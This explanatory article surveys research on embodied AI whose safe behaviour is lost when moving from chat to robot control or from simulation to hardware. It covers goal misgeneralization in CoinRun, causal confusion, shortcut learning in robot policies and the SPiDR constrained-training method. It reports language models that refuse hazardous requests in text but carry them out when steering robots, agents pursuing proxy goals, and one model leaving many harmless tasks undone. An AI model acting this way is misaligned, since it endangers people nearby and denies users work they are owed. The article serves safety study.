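# When Safe Behaviour Fails to Transfer: Robots and Other Embodied Agents Moved from Simulation or Another Domain

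## What it means for safe behaviour to transfer

An embodied agent, such as a robot arm, a walking robot or a driverless car, is an AI system that senses a physical or simulated world and acts in it through a body or vehicle. Many such agents learn in one setting and work in another, and they can keep their skills after the move but lose the behaviour that kept them safe. Suppose a household robot has learned in a simulator to put objects away. In a real kitchen, it picks up a knife, looks for a free surface and puts the knife in a child's toy box. The robot has done well by the standard of its training, because the knife is off the counter and nothing broke.

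*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested almost this situation on six large AI models. The models were told to clear a knife off a cutting board when the only free space was a child's toy box. When they gave a single answer, either advice about an imagined robot or a complete plan for one, they chose the toy box in 4 of 240 episodes. When the same models controlled the robot one action at a time, seeing the result of each action before choosing the next, the knife ended up in the toy box in 69 of 120 episodes. The models had the information about the toy box in every version, and only their connection to the robot changed. All the tests ran in text or in a simulator.

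### Policies, domains and transfer

An agent's policy is the rule it has learned for choosing actions based on what it observes. In a modern robot, the policy is usually a neural network that takes in camera images, joint positions and an instruction, and produces movements. A domain is the set of conditions the agent works under, meaning the physics, sensors, body, objects, instructions and people nearby. Developers train or test a policy in a source domain and then use it in a target domain. Transfer means using what the agent learned in the source domain in the target domain, with or without further training.

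Niu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Cross-Domain Policy Transfer for Embodied Agents*, give a formal version. Transfer is effective when

$$J_{tgt}(\pi_{src}) \ll J_{tgt}(h(\pi_{src})) \le J_{tgt}(\pi^*_{tgt})$$

Here $\pi_{src}$ is the policy from the source domain, $h$ is the developers' method of adapting it, $\pi^*_{tgt}$ is the best possible policy for the target, and $J_{tgt}$ measures how well a policy performs there. The adapted policy must perform much better than the unadapted one and can at most equal the best. The definition allows $J$ to count harm, but the survey's examples are cumulative reward and success rate. If $J$ measures only success rate, a robot that puts every object away gets a perfect score even if it puts knives in toy boxes.

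*Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* had already noted this gap in 2017. Research on transfer at the time mostly tried to reduce the number of trials a robot needs in each new environment, and did not examine what might go wrong when a policy first runs there, before any adaptation.

### How embodied agents learn

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical score (the reward) for them, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. Much of this trial and error happens in simulators because it is often expensive and harmful on hardware.

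In imitation learning, a person or a program demonstrates the task instead. Training makes the policy more likely to choose the demonstrator's action at each step by minimising $-\sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, l)$, where $a_t$ is the demonstrator's action at step $t$, $o_{\le t}$ is everything observed so far and $l$ is the instruction. No term in that sum concerns harm, so the policy learns careful conduct only to the extent that the demonstrators were careful, and only in the situations they demonstrated.

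Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. It matters here because few robot developers now start from scratch, and many begin with a vision-language model (VLM), which is trained on images and text and answers in text. A VLM can serve as a planner that turns "clear the table" into a list of skills for other software to carry out. Developers can also turn it into a vision-language-action model (VLA), which maps images and an instruction directly to robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. A visual encoder converts camera images into a form that a language model can process, the language model combines them with the instruction, and an action decoder produces the commands. The model is trained first on web data and then fine-tuned on robot demonstrations. One widely used collection holds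 about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. A VLA may therefore start with a good deal of written knowledge about knives and children, but learn its movements from recordings of robots doing tasks such as stacking cups.

### Five kinds of move

An agent can move from a simulator to hardware, from text to action, from one body to another, from one operating area to another, or from harmless objects to dangerous ones. How well safe behaviour transfers depends heavily on the kind of move.

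*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence. It tested language models on five instructions that were unsafe in their scenes, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The six models that were also run on a physical robot refused 72% of the requests in text. The same models refused 19% when they steered a simulated robot's gripper, and 18% over 612 trials on the real robot. Nearly all of the drop therefore came with the move from text to action rather than the move from simulator to hardware. The test used only five tasks with one wording each, but the contrast is too big to be explained by wording. It also challenges the habit of treating the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how a simulator and the real world behave, as the main concern.

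Moving a policy to a new robot body can cause collisions. *EmbodiSteer* (2026) trained a policy on demonstrations that people had recorded with a handheld gripper, then ran it on two different robot arms. The policy guided the gripper towards the task but did not account for the arm behind it, and the arm hit obstacles that the researchers added. Safety can also partly carry over to a new body. *CrossSafe* (2026) describes a learned safety filter, a separate component that corrects a policy's commands when it predicts harm. On a robot body absent from its training, the filter cut the collision rate from 64% to about 50%.

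A driverless car that moves from city streets to freeways keeps the same body, sensors and controls, but its speed changes, other drivers behave differently, and some actions carry different risks. Stopping, for example, is often the cautious choice on a side street but can be dangerous in a fast lane.

In the last kind of move, almost nothing changes except the potential for harm. For example, a kitchen robot's camera, arm and physics stay the same, but a knife replaces a wooden spoon. Niu and colleagues sort the gaps between domains into appearance, viewpoint, dynamics and body shape, and none of these describes that change. Alt's benchmark includes this spoon-and-knife comparison, and other researchers build similar pairs of scenes that need the same movements, one harmless and one dangerous.

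### Three senses of safety

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things people mean when they call a robot safe. Action safety means that the robot does not collide with things, exceed its joint limits or press too hard. Engineers understand these limits fairly well and have good methods for enforcing them. Decision safety concerns whether an act is right in its context; for example, a robot could set a soft toy on a hot stove without exceeding any force limit. Human-centred safety concerns the robot's conduct over time and whether people can predict, understand and trust it.

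The robot with the knife met the standard for action safety, since it gripped correctly and hit nothing, but it failed at decision safety. Human-centred safety declines more slowly. A parent who has watched the robot put things in the right drawers for a month has probably stopped checking them.

Kim, Chen and colleagues argue that no single mechanism covers all of these kinds of safety. A filter that prevents collisions cannot detect that a particular way of handing over a knife is dangerous, and a language model that can recognise the danger is too slow to stop a moving arm. These kinds of safety overlap, though. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) points out that an empty cup and a cup of water need different motions near electronics, so a judgement about context becomes a limit on movement. In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, Kim, Park and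 colleagues (2026) add procedural safety, which falls somewhere between action and decision and includes doing steps in the right order, such as closing a jar before lifting it.

### Success and safety as separate measurements

Cross-domain safety misalignment means that an agent can still do its tasks in the target domain but no longer avoids the harms that people had reason to expect it to avoid. Detecting it requires measuring the rates of task success and unsafe acts in both domains. Misalignment is likely if the agent succeeds about as often in the target domain as in the original one but acts unsafely more often.

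An expectation that safe behaviour will transfer needs a basis. A robot that has only moved wooden spoons has an unsafe rate of zero, but that rate is no evidence of how safely it would handle knives.

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MANIGUARD*, tested several VLAs on household tasks in a simulator and some of them on a physical robot arm. One task was to remove an object from among crowded tableware without dropping or toppling anything. Their counts for that task include an example of every combination of success and safety. In the table, π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T N1.6 are VLAs, and an "altered scene" means that the target object looked different or the objects were in different places.

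| | Safety kept | Safety lost |
|---|---|---|
| **Success kept** | Safe transfer. π0.5, familiar scene, simulator to hardware: success 24 → 26 of 30 runs, unsafe 0 → 0 | Cross-domain safety misalignment. π0.5, altered scene, simulator to hardware: success 18 → 27 of 30, unsafe 0 → 17 |
| **Success lost** | Loss of skill only. SmolVLA, original to reworded instruction, all in simulation: success 44 → 2 of 165, unsafe 0 → 0 | General breakdown. GR00T N1.6, altered scene, simulator to hardware: success 8 → 4 of 30, unsafe 0 → 16 |

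In the altered scene, π0.5 did better at the task on hardware than in simulation, but it broke the safety rule in more than half of its hardware runs. These numbers call for caution because thirty runs is a small sample, the physical scenes only approximately matched the simulated ones, and a human operator scored the physical runs while software scored the simulated ones. Also, no policy broke the rule in the simulated version of this task under any condition, possibly because the simulated tableware was too forgiving to reveal the problem.

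Agents often become less capable as well when they move to a new setting. In *SEAR* (2026), a robot control program that an AI model had developed through practice succeeded in 94.4% of simulated tests under familiar conditions, 66.0% with hardware faults and 47.7% after changes to the scene. A drop this large makes the rate of unsafe behaviour hard to interpret, because an agent can look safe when it is only failing too early in the task to do damage.

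Peng and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. VLAs without fine-tuning on their tasks completed fewer than 2% of them, yet kept to the safety rules in 78–83% of runs. In at least half of those safe runs the robot never touched an object that mattered. When it did touch one, it broke a rule 30–54% of the time. The overall rate is a product:

unsafe rate = share of runs in which the agent engages with the task × unsafe rate among those runs

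Before fine-tuning, SmolVLA engaged in 33% of runs and broke a rule in 51% of those, or 17% of all runs. After fine-tuning on safe demonstrations, it engaged in 89% of runs and broke a rule in 42% of those, or 37% of all runs. The overall rate of rule-breaking more than doubled because the model engaged more often, even though each encounter was somewhat safer. Conversely, an agent that loses skill in a new domain can have a lower unsafe rate without being any more careful.

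An agent that refuses often benefits in a similar way. In Alt's tests, GPT-6 Astra carried out few hazardous actions, but it also left 28% of the harmless tasks unfinished when it controlled the robot step by step. *BeSafe-Bench* (2026) also found that many failed runs broke safety requirements, so an agent that fails a task has not necessarily acted safely.

### Four ways the expected safety can be missing

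Some evidence suggests that safety is harder to transfer than skill, even between tasks in a single simulator. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to fly a simulated quadcopter by imitating a teacher. One teacher only steered towards the target position, while another also avoided forbidden regions. The networks copied both closely on targets from training, with errors of 0.33 for the first teacher and 0.61 for the second. On new targets, the errors rose to 25 and 145.

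They explain that safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way than behaviour without safety constraints. If no region is forbidden, a slightly different target calls for a slightly different flight, but if a forbidden region lies in between, the same change may call for a detour around the other side. For a simple class of linear systems exposed to disturbances, they prove a lower bound on how much more sharply the solution can change with the task when safety constraints apply. The bound can be arbitrarily large, but in some cases it is too weak to show any difference. The work covers only agents that learn by imitation.

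When an agent proves unsafe in its target domain, the safety that people expected can be missing in four ways:

1. Training never taught it.
2. The agent learned it through a cue that fails in the target.
3. The agent learned it with too little margin.
4. Later training weakened it.

The robot with the knife could have failed in any of these ways. Perhaps its simulator contained no children or toy boxes. Kim, Chen and colleagues note that even real-world datasets rarely include catastrophic failures. Or the robot may have learned to avoid only red toy boxes. Peng and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their own policies, whose rate of safe success often fell when only the appearance of the scene changed. A robot that learned to stay just within a limit on accumulated harm may exceed it on a slipperier floor, which is one reason developers use domain randomization, training across many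 simulators with varied physics. Or the robot may have started as a VLM that would have objected to the toy box, but lost that behaviour when it was fine-tuned on demonstrations in which robots always follow instructions.

An unsafe rate alone does not show which of these happened. The models Alt tested flagged the hazard before acting in 73% of their unsafe episodes, so ignorance of the danger explains only a minority of them. Alt guesses that safety training covers conversation far better than step-by-step control. If so, the models knew about the danger but had never learned to act on that knowledge while running a robot. The experiment cannot confirm this, because Alt observed the models only from outside. It does show that the loss is avoidable, because three of the six models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, had no measurable rise in unsafe acts between chat and robot control.

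## A game agent that learned the wrong goal

The standard example of an agent that learned the right behaviour through the wrong cue comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left edge of a level, jumps over obstacles and enemies, and scores by reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on the game and then moved the coin. The agent played as well as before, but it ran past the coin to where the coin used to be.

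The researchers call this failure goal misgeneralization. It occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new domain but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. The CoinRun agent has no physical body and harms nobody, but the game is useful because the researchers controlled everything in it and could move the coin without changing anything else.

### The moved coin

The agent trained by reinforcement learning for 200 million time steps on 100,000 procedurally generated levels. Its only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. Layouts, obstacles and enemies varied between levels, so a memorised sequence of moves would not have worked, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

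In the test levels, the coin could be anywhere the character could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and headed for the right-hand end, generally ignoring the coin.

The success rate alone can't show whether the agent was pursuing the coin, because a character crossing a level runs into many coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent gained the extra 3.63 points by avoiding monsters and lava. In one level it ended up jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent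 would hit an invisible coin, and their agent hit the real coin somewhat more often than that. The coin probably had some influence on the agent's behaviour, but not much.

During training, the coin, the wall and the right-hand end were always in the same place, so the agent might have been heading for the wall. To check, the researchers made the wall passable. The agent reached it 114 times and kept moving right through it every time.

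They also examined the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training. Its estimates were highest beside the wall and did not discernibly change when they added or removed a coin. One training run had therefore produced two components that responded to different stand-ins for the coin.

The failure became much rarer when 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, and rarer still as that share increased. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that even limited variation could prevent the failure. An agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level later found coins anywhere.

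### Why the reward did not settle the goal

The argument behind the experiment has four premises:

1. In the source domain, several goals earn the same reward. If the coin is always at the right-hand end, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" are worth the same 10 points.
2. Training adjusts the policy only in response to reward, so the reward gives it no reason to favour one of these goals over another.
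3. In the target domain, the goals call for different actions.
4. All of the goals need the same skills. Reward strengthens running, jumping and dodging in every training level, and these skills still work after the move.

An agent can therefore be fully competent in the target domain and still pursue a goal that nobody intended. The table shows this for two idealised policies that play without mistakes.

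| Policy | Coin at the right-hand end (training) | Coin on a ledge off the direct route (after the move) | Clears the obstacles? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 10 points | 10 points | In both |
| Go to the right-hand end | 10 points | 0 points | In both |

Under these premises, the reward alone doesn't determine which goal the agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that are rewarded more often, but it is hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn. In one of their mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and 89% of the time it went to the gem, which matched the original goal in colour but not in shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find coloured shapes in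 mazes and found that the agents usually followed shape over colour.

A few training levels that separate the goals may not be enough to rule out the wrong one. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove this with a short calculation. Put all scores on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels in which the two goals come apart. A policy that pursues the wrong goal everywhere loses at most 1 point on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so on average it scores at most $\alpha$ below the best possible policy. Training in practice also stops a little short of the best possible score, by some amount $\varepsilon$. If

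$$\alpha \le \varepsilon$$

then the policy with the wrong goal is good enough to be the one that training produces. Suppose that the goals come apart in a share $\beta$ of the target domain, and that pursuing the wrong one costs more than $C$ each time. The policy's average loss there is then more than $\beta C$, which can be large even when $\varepsilon$ is tiny.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a proof for the case where the two goals have exactly the same best policies throughout training. Both proofs show that training could produce a capable agent with the wrong goal, but experiments are needed to find out how often it does.

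### A brake light that predicts braking

A related problem in imitation learning is causal confusion, in which a policy that copies a demonstrator may come to rely on something that accompanies the demonstrator's actions instead of on what prompted them. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two driving policies trained on the same recordings of a human driver. Policy A's images show the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Policy B gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only B can drive, because A has learned to brake when the light is on.

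A fails even though it has strictly more information than B. In the recordings, braking lasts for many frames, and the light is already on in all but the first. The light is therefore an excellent predictor of braking, and it is much easier to detect than a pedestrian. But it predicts braking only because the driver has already seen the pedestrian and pressed the pedal. Once A is in control, the light stays off until A brakes, and A does not brake until the light comes on. B cannot see the dashboard, so it can fit the recordings only by using the road.

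In the notation of causal inference, training estimates $p(A \mid X)$, the driver's likely action $A$ given an observation $X$. Safe driving depends on $p(A \mid do(X))$, the driver's likely action if someone set $X$ from outside, for instance by switching the light on by hand. The two match for the pedestrian but differ for the light, because a driver would ignore a light that someone else had switched on.

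This failure can appear even when the road, the car and the camera stay the same. The source domain is a car driven by a human, and the target domain is the same car driven by the policy. Testing on more recordings of the human will not reveal the problem, because the light predicts braking in those too.

The dashboard example is an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues measured the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games. In Pong, they printed the previous action on the screen as a small number. Policies given the number predicted the expert's moves better but played worse. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in a near-photorealistic video game, where a policy given the car's recent path had a lower prediction error than one without it (0.834 against 0.989) but averaged more collisions (6.49 against 3.38). The collision counts varied widely, so the size of that difference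 is uncertain.

An extra input can cause the same problem in a current robot system. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) kept a large robot policy fixed and trained a small module to correct it, using moments when a human operator took over. The module's target was the difference between the operator's action and the policy's, $a_h - a_b$. If the module also receives $a_b$ as an input, it can learn to cancel the policy's action, and it then has to learn the operator's whole behaviour from a handful of examples. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad, the policy alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Adding the module raised this to 95% when it did not receive $a_b$ and lowered it to 40% when it did. Guo and colleagues argue that no amount of data removes the shortcut. Their proof shows something slightly weaker, that the module's task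 becomes equivalent to learning the operator's behaviour from scratch, which it could presumably do with enough data.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes the causal diagnosis and attributes most such failures to feedback. The policy's own actions lead it into situations that are rare in the demonstrations, where small errors compound. The paper recommends measuring this shift away from the demonstrations and correcting for it directly, rather than searching for the true causes. It grants that causes matter when something the policy cannot observe influences the demonstrator. On either account, low error on the demonstrations is poor evidence that a policy will brake.

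### Robot arms that follow the background

Recent work has found the same pattern in vision-language-action models, where the misleading cue is a camera angle or a tablecloth instead of the right-hand wall. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot demonstrations. When instructed in a simulator to "put the spoon on the towel", all three went for a can of Coke. The spoon and Coke tasks came from different laboratories' recordings, and the simulated scene looked like the one in the Coke recordings.

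They then reproduced the effect on a physical arm. They fine-tuned π0, a widely used VLA, on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from one camera position and demonstrations of another filmed from a second. When they swapped the camera positions, the arm tended to do the task it had been trained on from that position, and it followed the instruction only 20% of the time. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, eliminated the observed shortcut and raised success to 75%.

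The data is only part of the explanation. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on identical simulated demonstrations in which each task had its own camera angle. When they tested tasks from other tasks' camera angles, π0 attempted the wrong task in 99% of trials and SmolVLA in none, but SmolVLA completed the task in only 10% of these trials.

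Their physical test comes closest to CoinRun. A two-armed robot had to put a cup on the left or right target, as instructed. In training, the left-hand task always came with a purple cup and a blue towel in the background, and the right-hand task with a green cup and no towel. One SmolVLA variant succeeded in every trial that kept these pairings. When the pairings were swapped, it could still handle a cup as well as before, but it attempted the wrong side every time.

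The same researchers largely trained this behaviour away. During training, they added a classifier that tried to guess the task from the model's image features, and they adjusted the features to make its guesses fail. This made the instruction easier to use than the image for identifying the task. The model trained this way succeeded in all of the crossed trials. However, the experiment used only one trained model per condition and a choice between two tasks, and in simulation the method failed in one of three training runs of π0.5.

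None of these robots did anything dangerous. The experiments show robot arms competently doing the wrong task. We can only infer that the same would happen with a dangerous task, though the inference is a fairly small step. A robot that avoids only red toy boxes has the same weakness.

### Robustness and the word "goal"

Langosco and colleagues treat goal misgeneralization as a failure to generalise, but they separate it from failures in which an agent becomes incompetent. Their formal test compares how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were following a fixed rule from what it sees to what it does. Goal misgeneralization occurs when goal pursuit makes the path more probable and the reward is low. In a small grid world, the test gave goal pursuit a probability of 0.9999 for paths that led reliably to the old goal position,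 and 0.07 for paths on which the agent wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the test is more useful for clarifying the concept than for checking a robot.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that predicting the effects of its actions more accurately usually makes an agent less clumsy, but also makes it more effective at pursuing a wrong goal if it has one. More accurate physics can help a walking robot that slips on a real floor, but it would have made the CoinRun agent faster at running past the coin.

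Another objection is that "goal" claims too much about a neural network. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either by watching behaviour or by searching inside a model. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), however, offers a formal measure based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a system has goals to the extent that assuming them helps to predict it. The CoinRun result gives the objection some support, because the agent's critic and its behaviour tracked different things.

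Brown and Young found evidence for the other side. They put each of their agents in mazes with pairs of objects, many of which it had never seen in training, and recorded which object it reached first. A single score per object correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of held-out pairs, although nothing in the training required such consistency. Preferences from a first round of training also persisted through a second round with a different target, so an agent's latest task may be a poor guide to what it will do elsewhere. These were small networks in toy mazes, but they behaved as if they had goals in Dennett's modest sense, which is all that the four premises require.

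### How much variety is enough

Varied training data can remove the problem, but the amount needed differs between tasks, so the 2% result in CoinRun does not carry over to other tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on three maze tasks, varying the share of levels that separated the intended goal from a stand-in. In one task, a 1% share was enough. In the other two, agents kept pursuing the stand-in until the share reached about 10%.

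The kind of variety matters more than the amount. CoinRun's 100,000 levels varied in everything except the coin's position. When Xing and colleagues went from two camera positions to ten for a simulated robot but gave each task its own position, success on new combinations fell to zero, because each new position was another cue that identified the task. Their third object helped because it appeared under both cameras, which broke the link between camera and task.

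A developer who does not know which link to break can automate part of the search. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that train the agent more often on levels where its score is furthest below the best achievable score. An agent that ignores the cheese in a maze scores poorly when the cheese has moved, so training soon concentrates on those levels. They prove that an ideal version of this method prevents goal misgeneralization. In one maze task, the practical versions worked when only 1% of levels separated the intended goal from the wrong one, while ordinary training failed. In a harder task with keys and chests, one practical version did worse than ordinary training because its estimate of the best achievable score was wrong. The method also assumes that developers can generate situations that separate the goals and score them correctly. For a household robot, the simulator would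 need to include a child's toy box, and the reward would need to count a knife inside it as a failure.

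## A race car and a walking robot trained in simulation

The agents in the previous section learned to pursue the wrong thing, but a robot can learn the right safety limit, keep to it throughout training and still exceed it on hardware. This can happen because the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one or the motors respond a little later. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports this failure on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. It also presents a training method that kept both robots within their limits, and proves that the method works under certain assumptions. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim and colleagues) describes the same risk for robot arms. An arm may place objects as accurately as before but press too hard, or it may still avoid collisions but leave too little room to recover from a mistake.

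### A reward and a budget

Developers often write a safety limit into training as a constrained decision problem. At each step the agent receives a reward for progress on its task and, separately, a cost $c_t$ for harm or risk. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward, $C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right]$ is the expected total cost, and $d$ is the limit the developers set on that cost. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later costs count a little less than earlier ones.

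The race car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles. The penalty for touching an obstacle was the car's kinetic energy at that moment, so a crash carried a larger penalty than a gentle bump. The car also received a penalty of 1 for every time step it spent outside the arena. The four-legged robot, a Unitree Go1, had to follow commands to walk and turn. It received a penalty of 1 for every time step in which any joint was in the outermost quarter of its range, because extreme joint positions can make the legs collide with each other and bring the robot down.

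If the developers subtracted the cost from the reward, a car could earn enough reward from speed to outweigh its collisions. A budget prevents this, because no amount of reward makes up for a cost above $d$. Below $d$, however, cost carries no penalty. If taking more risk earns more reward, the best policy in training will use the whole budget and leave no margin for a higher cost on hardware.

The budget also applies to the average cost over many runs, so with $d = 5$, a policy is acceptable if its cost is 0 in 19 out of 20 runs and 100 in the other.

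This way of stating the problem is older than SPiDR. *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer* used it in 2017, with expected damage as the cost. As and colleagues write that two 2020 papers, one by Russel and colleagues and the other by Mankowitz and colleagues, were among the first to combine it with uncertainty about the robot's physics in deep reinforcement learning.

### Why an average can hide danger

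$J$ and $C$ depend on the physics of the robot's surroundings, and developers who train in simulation do not know the real physics exactly. The usual answer is domain randomization, which here means varying settings such as friction, mass or motor strength. If $\xi$ stands for the settings of one simulator, the constrained problem becomes

$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[J_\xi(\pi)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[C_\xi(\pi)\right] \le d$$

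The constraint now applies to the average cost across simulators. Suppose a policy for a car is tested on three simulated floors and the budget is 5.

| Simulated floor | Expected cost | Within the budget of 5? |
|---|---|---|
| High friction | 1 | Yes |
| Medium friction | 3 | Yes |
| Low friction | 8 | No |
| Average | 4 | Yes |

The policy passes, but a real car on a floor like the third one incurs a cost of 8. Training included the dangerous floor and recorded the cost there, but the lower costs on the two easier floors offset it in the average. Adding two more high-friction floors with a cost of 1 each would lower the average to 2.8 without making the car any safer.

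An obvious remedy is to require a cost of at most 5 on every floor. Methods that do this exist, and some come with proofs, but during training they have to search for the worst simulator and the best policy at the same time. The worst simulator for reward may also differ from the worst one for cost. As and colleagues say that developers rarely use these methods because they would have to change their training software significantly.

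Checking every simulator does not help if all of them are wrong in the same direction. As and colleagues construct an example with two actions, here called bold and cautious. Each leads either to a state that brings both reward and cost or to a state that brings neither. In every simulator, the bold action leads to the costly state 60% of the time and the cautious one 50%. In reality, the figures are 70% and 60%. The budget allows 60%, so training picks the bold action, which earns more reward and is just within the budget in simulation, but the real robot then exceeds its budget. The same construction works for any smaller error.

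Training also tends to produce policies that exploit a simulator's errors, because some of those errors lead to higher reward. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) sketches a proof with a five-state example in which the shortest simulated route to the goal passes through a state from which the real robot cannot recover. The best policy in simulation takes that route and fails completely when deployed.

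### A bound on the real cost

As and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much a policy can cost on the real robot:

$$C_{real}(\pi) \le \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[C_\xi(\pi)\right] + \frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi,s,a}\left[D_\xi(s,a)\right]$$

The first term on the right is the average simulated cost, which plain domain randomization already keeps within the budget. The second term is an allowance for the simulators' errors.

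In that second term, $D_\xi(s,a)$ is the distance between the simulated and real results of taking action $a$ in state $s$. If the simulated car stops 10 cm short of where the real car stops, the distance is 10 cm. When the results are partly random, $D_\xi$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average shift that would make the simulated outcomes match the real ones. The expectation is over the states and actions that the policy encounters in simulation.

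The constant $L$ limits how sharply the expected future cost can change with the state. It is large if a few centimetres can separate a clear path from a crash. The factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ accounts for errors recurring at every step and equals 99 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

With $L = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, an average error of only 0.01 per step adds 0.99 to the bound. In the example with three floors, the average cost of 4 leaves an allowance of 1, so the bound could guarantee that the policy is safe only if the average error were about 0.01 or less. If the real cost is 8, the bound's second term must be at least 4.

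A policy can bring the bound below the budget by incurring less cost in simulation or by avoiding situations that the simulators predict badly. Driving more slowly often does both. Plain domain randomization does not penalize a policy for entering badly predicted situations, because its constraint includes only the cost in simulation.

### Adding disagreement to the cost

Nobody can calculate $D$ in advance, since doing so would require the real physics. SPiDR uses disagreement among simulators as a substitute. During training, each step goes as follows:

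1. The policy chooses an action in the current simulated state.
2. The simulator running the episode computes the next state, the reward and the cost $c$ as usual.
3. A group of other simulators, with different physical settings, start from the same state, take the same action and predict the next state.
4. The program calculates the variance of these predictions for each component of the state, such as position or speed, and adds the variances together to get $v(s,a)$.
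5. The training algorithm receives a higher cost, $\tilde{c} = c + \lambda\, v(s,a)$, and has to keep the total within the same budget $d$.

The episode then continues from the state computed in step 2. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much cost a given amount of disagreement adds.

For example, three simulators might predict braking distances of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 m for a slow car. The variance is 0.01, which adds 0.1 to the cost if $\lambda$ is 10. At a higher speed, they might predict 1.0, 1.3 and 1.6 m, which raises the variance to 0.09 and the added cost to 0.9. The fast policy that passed with an average cost of 4 may now have a cost of 6 and fail, so training has to find one that brakes earlier.

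The method's main practical attraction is that developers can keep their existing simulators and training algorithm. In simulated tests that varied the number of simulators, eight were enough to keep the robots within budget, and using up to 32 slowed training only slightly.

If $\lambda$ is too small, the margin is too thin, and if it is too large, no policy can satisfy the constraint. As and colleagues start with a value that makes the penalty roughly as large as the ordinary cost. They then run the policy on the real robot and lower $\lambda$ step by step until the measured cost is close to the budget.

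The paper calls its method "zero-shot", meaning that the policy is safe on hardware without any training there. This is accurate for the first policy deployed if the initial $\lambda$ was large enough, and choosing a large enough value takes some prior knowledge of how good the simulator is. The final setting, however, came from trials on the robot.

### The hardware tests

As and colleagues trained policies for both robots with plain domain randomization and with SPiDR. The policies trained with plain domain randomization met their constraints in simulation but violated them by a wide margin on both real robots. The SPiDR policies met their constraints on both real robots. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the Go1 experiment with a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

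The car trained with plain randomization often overshot its target, so it also did worse at its task than the more cautious SPiDR car. On the Go1, however, both methods lost a similar amount of reward when moved to hardware. The robot trained with plain randomization could still follow its commands but no longer kept its joints out of the risky range, which is close to cross-domain safety misalignment. These violations were entries into a precautionary zone, and most did not necessarily cause damage.

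As and colleagues ran each car policy five times and each Go1 policy ten times. They repeated the training with five random seeds, so the results for one method rest on roughly 25 car runs and 50 Go1 runs. This is enough to show a large difference between two methods, but it gives little information about rare accidents. If a policy had a 10% chance of a serious crash in each run, there would be no crash in five trials 59% of the time, and none in ten trials 35% of the time. There are also only five training runs per method from which to estimate how much the outcome varies between training runs, since repeated trials of one policy don't measure that variation.

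The researchers also compared SPiDR with RAMU, an earlier algorithm designed to make policies robust to errors in the simulator. With RAMU, the Go1 followed the commands in 12% of trials, with a standard error of 4.8 points, and fell in the rest. With SPiDR, it completed every trial without falling. However, RAMU trained in a single simulator, without domain randomization, which makes the comparison less informative. As and colleagues think this is the main reason RAMU failed, and they suggest combining the two. In simulation, RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on four standard control tasks but clearly worse on a simulated version of the race car.

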